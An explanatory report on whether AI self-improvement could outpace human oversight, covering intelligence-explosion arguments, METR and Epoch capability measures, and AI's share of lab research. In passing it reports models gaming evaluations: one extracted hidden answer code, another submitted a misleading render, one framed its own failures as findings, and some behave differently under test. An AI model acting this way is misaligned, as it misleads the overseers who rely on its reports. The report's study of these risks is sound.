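# Can AI progress outpace human oversight? Research speed, dangerous capability and the forecasts

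## What it would mean for AI to outpace oversight

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use their AI systems to do the research behind the next ones. Some researchers expect this to make AI improve faster than people can test, understand and govern it. Some also think it could produce an existential threat, meaning one that could kill humanity or permanently take away its control of its future. Others regard these systems as ordinary software tools and expect progress to level off. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports both views from a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held for AI companies, officials and academics.

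Capability is what an AI system can do, measured by the tasks it completes. Oversight is everything people inside and outside AI companies do to test, monitor, understand, correct or stop AI systems.

### How companies build a frontier model, and who checks it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Its core is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, computers run huge amounts of text and other data through the network and gradually adjust the numbers until it predicts the data well. In post-training, developers adjust the same network further by rewarding answers that people prefer. On mathematics and coding problems, they also let the model make many attempts and reinforce the ones that succeed. Because no engineer writes the resulting behaviour line by line, developers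 find out what they have built largely by testing it.

Compute, data and algorithms are three of the four inputs to AI progress. Compute is the computing power used to train models, run them and try out ideas. The largest training runs of 2025 probably took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*), and a run can last three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Data is what the network learns from. Algorithms are the methods, and better ones raise algorithmic efficiency, which means the same capability takes less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model,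 by a factor of 700 in seven years.

The fourth input is research labour, which Toner and colleagues divide roughly by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve compute. Research engineers write the code, monitor the runs, fix bugs and build datasets. AI systems can now do some of this work, which creates a feedback loop because better models are also better at research. Chan and colleagues concentrate on the software side of this loop because it is the fastest. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

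Oversight begins with developers, who train models to refuse dangerous requests, put filters around them and monitor how customers use them, expecting one layer to catch what another misses. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth. Outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, run their own tests. Governments have begun to require reports, but Chan and colleagues find that the existing rules either cover the use of AI for research inside companies poorly or do not specify what to measure. That gap matters because companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so by the time an outsider who waits for the release can examine a model, it may already have helped to build its successor.

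### Three senses of "outpace"

In the plainest sense, AI outpaces oversight when its capability grows faster than people's ability to oversee it. The two growth rates are hard to compare because oversight has no agreed unit, whereas capability can be measured by, for example, the length of task that a system can complete. The problem is easier to picture as a backlog. Suppose a company finishes a much better system every six months, and its evaluators need nine months to examine one properly. They fall three months further behind with every system, even though they are no worse at their job. More evaluators or a slower schedule would fix this.

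A capability can also arrive before its safeguards are ready, even if growth is quite modest. Chan and colleagues give the example of models with dangerous biological abilities that appear before adequate protection against misuse. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture and administer each dose of vaccine. In computer security, attack and defence both consist largely of software and could keep pace with each other, but the work people do can still lag. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the company's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that the bottleneck moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them.

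In the last sense, AI outpaces oversight when people cannot judge a system's work however long they have. Toner and colleagues report that researchers already struggle to understand fully what today's systems produce. Chan and colleagues add that people who stop taking part in the research may lose the expertise they would need to spot a problem, and that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee AI. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to find better ways to check, which exist for some kinds of work. For example, a proof-checking program can confirm a mathematical proof for someone who could never have found it, but no such program can confirm that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tried.

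Chess programs have long been stronger than any human player. A grandmaster may study one of their moves for a week without seeing the point, though anyone can see who won. These programs are not a threat, because a chess move changes nothing outside the board and the owner can switch the program off. Superhuman ability therefore matters to the argument only where the ability is dangerous, which makes computer security more worrying than mathematics. Chan and colleagues allow that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as these two long before it does so generally, and that this would give society more time.

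Suppose a country lets a system that nobody understands run its electricity grid, and the system improves by only a few per cent a year. Evaluators have time to test every version, but they may not know what the results mean. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that some current models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Ten years of good results from a system like that would be weak evidence that it was safe. This example and the fast-improving chess program show that a system's rate of improvement doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. But fast improvement makes a dangerous system worse, because people have less time to prepare safeguards or learn how it works.

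### From Turing to the "intelligence explosion"

Alan Turing raised this worry as early as 1951, writing that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage the machines would probably take control. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity* and traces the mechanism that later writers adopted to the statistician I. J. Good, who had described it by 1959.

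In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then build one at the level of a baby for many times the expense, and one at the level of the baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected this to lead to "explosive" development in science, meaning far faster than any science had ever seen, and guessed that it would happen in 1978. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought this unlikely. In a note that bears on the problem of judging a system's work, Good suggested that we should tend to say a machine has made a judgement when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision.

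The classic version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes the passage with its last clause, which people often leave off. The machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good nevertheless wrote in the abstract of his 1965 paper that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

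The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably", because the fact that a machine can design a better one does not settle how much better, or how soon. If one generation gains 10 points on some scale, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the improvements never stop but their total never reaches 20. Good's conclusion needs a further assumption, such as the "proportionality thesis" that the philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2010, quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026): increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Whether anything like that holds for AI research is an empirical question. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input slows the process.

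The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" and plausibly coined it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he pictured a single "seed AI" designed to improve itself, and advised its builders to plan for a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours. He thought a very rapid rise was the most likely outcome as well as the prudent one to prepare for. Current accounts instead describe a company in which people, AI systems and data centres together produce the next model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accordingly treats self-improvement as a property of that whole system rather than of a lone autonomous agent.

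### Two terms with several meanings

Writers who agree about the facts can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they define the term differently. As METR observes in a research note, everyone means some feedback from the capability of models to the making of better models, but some count any feedback, others only feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only a process that runs without people. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) includes cases where humans do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. A company whose models write most of the code while its people choose the experiments already meets Ord's definition but not Anthropic's.

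The meaning of "intelligence explosion" also varies. Chan and colleagues use it for a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use the mathematical sense, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. Ord shows that some curves grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, so decades of progress might fit into a year without meeting the mathematical definition. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity, since every real process runs into some limit.

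The broad sense of recursive self-improvement is more useful for asking how strong the feedback is, because it doesn't assume an answer. From here on, the term means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build still better ones. "Full automation" means that people no longer take part. In an intelligence explosion, years of AI progress happen in months or less. Self-sustaining acceleration, a term from Cunningham and colleagues, falls between recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. It means that progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. Chan and colleagues regard it as necessary for an explosion that comes from software alone.

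### The argument in five premises

Good's inference had one machine and one step. The present-day argument has more parts, and the paper by Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, contains most of them. Laid out as premises, it runs:

1. AI systems take over most or all of the research that produces new AI systems.
2. This speeds up AI progress, perhaps to the point of self-sustaining acceleration.
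3. The progress reaches systems able to threaten humanity.
4. Oversight has steps that cannot speed up as much.
5. Nobody slows development down enough for oversight to catch up.

If all five premises hold, such systems arrive while people still cannot reliably test, correct or stop them. Denying any one premise weakens the conclusion, and moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, supposing the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33% chance, or 77% if each gets 95%. These numbers are only illustrative and cover only this route. People could also lose control without any acceleration, as the badly understood electricity system above shows.

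Doubts about premise 1 usually concern AI's judgement. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remains well behind them at choosing goals. If that gap lasts, part of research will still move at human speed. Anthropic argues that progress would still compound, because each researcher would direct far more work than before.

Experts at the Georgetown workshop disagreed about premise 2, which depends on whether research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. If the premise is false, AI progress continues at today's pace, which may already be too fast for some kinds of oversight. Premise 3 requires more than cleverness, as the chess program showed.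 The system must also have some means of doing harm on that scale, either through people who misuse it or by escaping human control.

Premise 4 rests on processes that AI cannot make faster. Anthropic notes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or make an election happen sooner than the constitution dictates. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risk more than the safety research, company deliberation and public understanding that reduce it. The best reply is that AI can do safety research too, which Chan and colleagues accept as a possibility. How much this helps depends on how much of oversight is research rather than waiting, deciding or persuading.

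Premise 5 is about what companies and governments choose to do. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, whatever they think of the effects. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that a pause by one company alone would mainly change who is in front. Governments could require every developer to slow down, but they have to decide on incomplete evidence. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm, according to the 2026 safety report as summarized in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

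## How fast AI capability is growing

Two measures dominate the debate about the pace of AI. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, and the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score. Both show faster progress since 2024 than before, though by different amounts, and both work less well on the newest models.

### METR's time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models. Most benchmarks stop being informative within a few years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in 2020, and that the leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores have almost no room to rise. There is also no obvious way to compare scores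 on different benchmarks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper behind METR's measure, proposed human working time as a common unit. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. The paper used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to many hours.

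METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the effect of very slow attempts. A model attempts each task six times, inside a program that lets it run commands and use tools. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR normally counts those as failures.

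Finally METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Suppose *h* is 16 hours and β is 0.5. For a one-hour task, (1/16)<sup>0.5</sup> is 1/4, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%. Real models look much like this. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives about 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

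A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they take people. It is often misread as the time the system can work on its own, but AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its human timings to those of a new hire or freelancer, because someone who already knows a project would finish the same work sooner.

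### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index estimates capability from benchmark scores, without measuring how long tasks take people. It uses at least four scores for each model, from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. A statistical procedure estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A teacher could compare students who sat different exams in the same way. If Ana took exams 1 and 2 and Ben took exams 2 and 3, the teacher could use their marks on exam 2 to place them on one scale, then use their other marks to estimate how hard exams 1 and 3 were.

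Epoch's index has an arbitrary scale, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful, as Globaia notes in its presentation of the data. Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can move earlier scores by a few points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, has appeared at both 166 and 169.

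A single score also hides differences between subjects, which matter for how much AI can speed up AI research, since that research relies heavily on programming. Jaeho Lee splits the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 despite a lower overall score.

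### The speed-up of 2024

In METR's original data, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year (METR, 2026). GPT-2 could manage tasks that take a programmer two seconds, and GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024. It was the company's first full reasoning model, a type that works through a problem in writing before answering. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

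Growth since 2024 has been much faster than the old trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's early 2026 update, puts it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's current fit for models since 2023 is slightly slower, at about sevenfold a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports the doubling time for that fit as about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

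Growth in Epoch AI's index sped up at about the same time. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. Epoch AI applied the same kind of analysis to METR's time horizons and found a 40% acceleration starting in October 2024. In a newer estimate, it finds that reasoning models have advanced by 14 points a year since the first ones came out in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Three of the four capability measures Epoch AI compared showed strong evidence of a speed-up, but several different curves fitted each of the three well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

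It is harder to tell whether progress has sped up again. The best score on the index in November 2025 was 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. That is a gain of 20 points in a year when the trend would have given 14. They call the gain notable but point out that it is one data point.

A second acceleration would be important because AI's growing share of AI research might produce one. But the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The industry's best score followed OpenAI first and Anthropic later, so the field can appear to have sped up twice even though each company sped up only once. The likely cause,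 on this account, is large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards models for successful attempts at problems and which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI. If that is right, Anthropic's scores should now rise at a faster but steady rate. Feedback from AI research would make that rate keep increasing.

The reinforcement learning boom may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning uses a large share of compute. A company that devotes 1% of its compute to it can increase that share tenfold without buying more chips, but at 50% the share can at most double. After that, growth has to come from more hardware or better methods.

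### What an extrapolation gives

If a time horizon starts at *H*<sub>0</sub> and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is *H*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>m/d</sup>. The table starts from Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, whose horizon METR puts at 16 hours or more. It shows what the horizon would be in mid-2028, 26 months later, and when it would reach 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year.

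| Doubling time | Horizon in mid-2028 | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019–2025 trend) | about 210 hours | spring 2030 |
| 129 days (METR's current fit) | about 1,100 hours | autumn 2028 |
| 4 months | about 1,450 hours | summer 2028 |
| 3 months | about 6,500 hours | early 2028 |

The date depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, every date in the last column comes one doubling earlier, or three to seven months. Switching from a seven-month to a three-month doubling time moves the date by more than two years. People who agree about what today's models can do may therefore disagree by years about when a given capability will arrive. The data do not yet rule out either a return to the old trend or another speed-up.

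Such extrapolations can also fail within months. One research team's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that by 2028 models would be able to do tasks longer than 7 minutes without any written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that Astra has probably reached 15 to 40 minutes already, though the estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly all of the test tasks.

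### Compute, money and better methods

The growth in AI capability depends on rapid growth in computing power and spending. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity installed each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending at the leading companies has risen faster, growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

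Raw computing speed understates what the new chips can do for AI agents, because agents also depend heavily on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents matters for automating AI research because it determines how many agents a company could have doing research at once.

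Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to estimate. Published estimates of its growth range from about 1.5-fold to about 10-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. A narrow measure is how much less compute a better design or training method needs to reach the same result on the same data. A broader one is how little compute a later model needs to match a level of capability that an earlier model reached. Broad estimates tend to be higher because the later model may also have better data, more post-training or a stronger model's answers to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold over seven years, which works out at about 2.5-fold a year.

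Prices are sometimes used to estimate how fast AI methods are improving. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower prices, so better methods may explain only part of the drop.

If a company triples its training compute in a year, a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency makes that equivalent to 4.5 times as much compute with the old methods, while a 10-fold gain makes it equivalent to 30 times as much. A software-driven acceleration would depend on the rate of efficiency gains, which is also the number people know least about.

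### When the tasks run out

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if some of the test tasks are too hard for the model. In its February 2026 progress report, METR said that even its enlarged set had few such tasks left. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Timothy Lee that adding or removing a single task might have turned an estimate of 14.5 hours into 8 or 20.

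Longer tasks would help, but someone has to do them first to measure how long they take. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, with measured human times for only five and estimates for the other 26.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such runs as failures gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers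 none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than a year and a half of progress at METR's current trend, so the choice of how to score cheating can change the result more than a new generation of models does.

The 16-hour ceiling is a limit of the test. In April 2026, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which AI agents completed some programming tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. In November, METR judged that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). This is a problem for oversight because any rule tied to a measured level of capability needs a test that still works at that level.

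### Benchmarks and paid work

METR's tasks, unlike most jobs, come with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests on it.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in its announcement of the model.

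Some of this sixteenfold rise in a year came from a better test setup rather than better models. By July the testers were giving agents professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent to criticise drafts. This is fair, since companies can do the same. Grading the projects still requires people. An automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured, but a judge had to open the 3D file to see this.

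The freelance projects are also evidence against describing a model by a single time horizon, because success on this index does not fall as the work takes people longer. Current models finish some programming and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician could write down quickly.

The results look much less favourable in Epoch's test of AI on its own work. In the first round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks based on what its staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee, but a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so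 low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard.

A model can match professionals on 41% of paid projects and still fail Epoch's standard, partly because the work is different. A freelance brief usually contains what the freelancer needs, whereas Epoch's tasks require more context and judgement. The rest of the gap arises because every part of a project has to be right. If a project has ten requirements, and success on each is independent of the others, a model that meets each requirement 65% of the time completes only about 1% of projects. At 69% it completes 2.5%, and at 92% it completes more than 40%. The actual projects are not this tidy, but the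 calculation shows how steady improvement on the parts can look like a sudden leap in finished work. It also means that failing Epoch's standard now is weak evidence that models will take a long time to meet it. Epoch has already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

### Straight lines and exponential curves

Capability on Epoch's index rises in a roughly straight line, while METR's time horizon grows exponentially. Ord uses chess ratings to explain why these trends don't contradict each other. The ratings, known as Elo scores, are logarithms of a player's strength. Ignoring draws, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If a program gains 100 points every year, its Elo score rises in a straight line, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 each year. Both descriptions are correct, and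 neither is more natural for chess. Similarly, METR's current trend is exponential when measured in hours, but steady at 2.8 a year when measured in doublings.

A time-horizon curve can rise to infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a machine runs before it breaks down. A system that stopped making mistakes on METR's kinds of task would have an infinite horizon, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. A plot of its success rate would level off at 100%.

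Whether AI progress is exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. A sudden change of pace is less sensitive to that choice. If progress doubles in speed from one month to the next, it does so on any scale that is a smooth function of the first. The break in 2024 is therefore better evidence of acceleration than the gentle curvature people look for in later data. The date on which a model first completes a particular task, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided, does not depend on the scale at all. Those dates are more useful than the shape of the curve to people who need to have safeguards ready by then.

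## How much AI research AI systems already do

Benchmarks measure what AI systems can do in tests. It is harder to find out how much real research AI companies already hand over to these systems, and almost all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both published detailed figures in 2026, but these measure different things and are easy to confuse.

Suppose a researcher used to spend half of each week writing code and the other half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. An AI system then takes over all the coding and needs none of the researcher's time. AI now writes 100% of the code and does 50% of the research work, measured by the hours people used to need for it. The researcher gets twice as much done in a week. But even if this happens to everyone at the company, the company's AI progress less than doubles, because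 experiments also need compute and the company has no more of it than before. A journalist could truthfully report any of these four measures as the effect of AI on research.

### Share of code and share of research

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company introduced its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic counts the lines that reach production and that its records attribute to Claude. The count is conservative because the records have gaps and automatic tools generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code. Infobae reports, citing a securities filing, that the company's own figure has since passed 90% (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*,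 October 2026).

Anthropic's typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. For the third quarter, Infobae reports more than 45 times the 2024 level. That is more than a fivefold rise in one quarter, and useful work is unlikely to have grown that much. Code now takes so little effort to produce that people ask for things they would never have written by hand. Some of these are valuable. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

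Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research as a whole AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Anthropic listed what its researchers do by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated AI's part in it on an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

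By this method, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. Claude therefore collaborated on about two-thirds of the work without leading it, and a rater who drew the line between "collaborates" and "leads" slightly differently could get a very different headline figure. The rater was Claude itself, which is another reason for caution. The rise since February is more informative than the August figure, provided that the ratings for both months used the same standard.

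OpenAI's best-known figure measures how long its AI agents run. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as one agent-workday. An agent that spends all night on a dead end therefore adds more than one that solves the problem in ten minutes. A researcher can also run four agents at once and use the work of only one. The figure doesn't mean that AI did three-quarters of OpenAI's research, or that researchers became four times as productive.

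OpenAI's researchers have quickly increased their use of coding agents. At the start of the year, the median researcher used them only modestly. By August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 worth. According to an earlier OpenAI report, median use within the research department increased 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that they had much more compute.

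OpenAI also said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not include choosing the tasks, and OpenAI does not expect an automated AI researcher until 2028.

### How much more a researcher gets done

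In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. It asked how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The models were older and the programmers had less practice with AI, but METR (2026) still thinks the most serious problem with surveys is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk,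 partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

Randomised trials would be better, but they have become hard to run. When METR (2026) tried to repeat its own trial, many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. AI probably helps these developers most, so a trial without them would tend to underestimate the speed-up. METR also could not reliably time developers who had several agents working at once.

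Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree, tried to work out productivity from the code instead. The calculation treats research output as the product of code and everything else, each raised to a power equal to the share of time it used to take:

output = code<sup>β</sup> × other work<sup>1−β</sup>

If the amount of code rises by a factor of *M* and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of *M*<sup>β</sup>, where β is the share of a researcher's time originally spent on coding. With a share of one half, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code raises output by a factor of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8.

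Kwa found that this answer depends little on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers who code faster will shift their time to other things. Coding must then have become about 23 times faster for the amount of code to rise eightfold, and output rises 2.75-fold, largely because of the time this frees. If extra code is a good substitute, researchers will code most of the day, so a fivefold speed-up in coding is enough to explain the eightfold increase, and output rises 2.9-fold.

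This agreement is a coincidence and holds only for increases of about eightfold. For the third quarter's 45-fold increase, the same model gives anything from about 4 to 12. All these results also assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa points to evidence from METR's 2025 trial that developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though that estimate is very uncertain. Kwa's central estimate for the second quarter, which allows for this and for code that is barely useful, was 2.5.

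### From productivity to progress

Anthropic reported the fourfold survey result in April 2026, in the document that accompanied Mythos Preview. The company added that this was far from enough to double its rate of AI progress, which "would require uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Taken literally, that means people would have to become about 40 times as productive.

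Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and estimates that about fivefold would be enough. It prefers to measure productivity by how many times faster staff would have to do everything, including thinking and meetings, for the company to do equally well without AI. It calls this serial labour acceleration. A fourfold gain is hard to reach by this measure. People may finish today's tasks four times faster with AI partly because they have chosen tasks that AI is good at, which would not be enough. Quadrupling the number of staff would also fall short, since four people rarely get four times as much done as one.

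The estimate has two steps. If staff work *L* times as fast and have *C* times as much compute for experiments, then

pace of research = L<sup>0.55</sup> × C<sup>0.45</sup>

Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research of this kind and one-third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. So

pace of AI progress = 2/3 × pace of research + 1/3

If compute stays the same and staff work four times as fast, research goes about 2.15 times as fast and AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of AI progress requires research to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes an *L* of about 5.3. If everyone at a company doubled their output, like the researcher who no longer had to code, AI progress would be about 1.3 times as fast. Kwa also uses the first formula but gives 3.5 as the acceleration needed for a doubling, because Kwa asks what would double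 the pace of research and excludes training runs.

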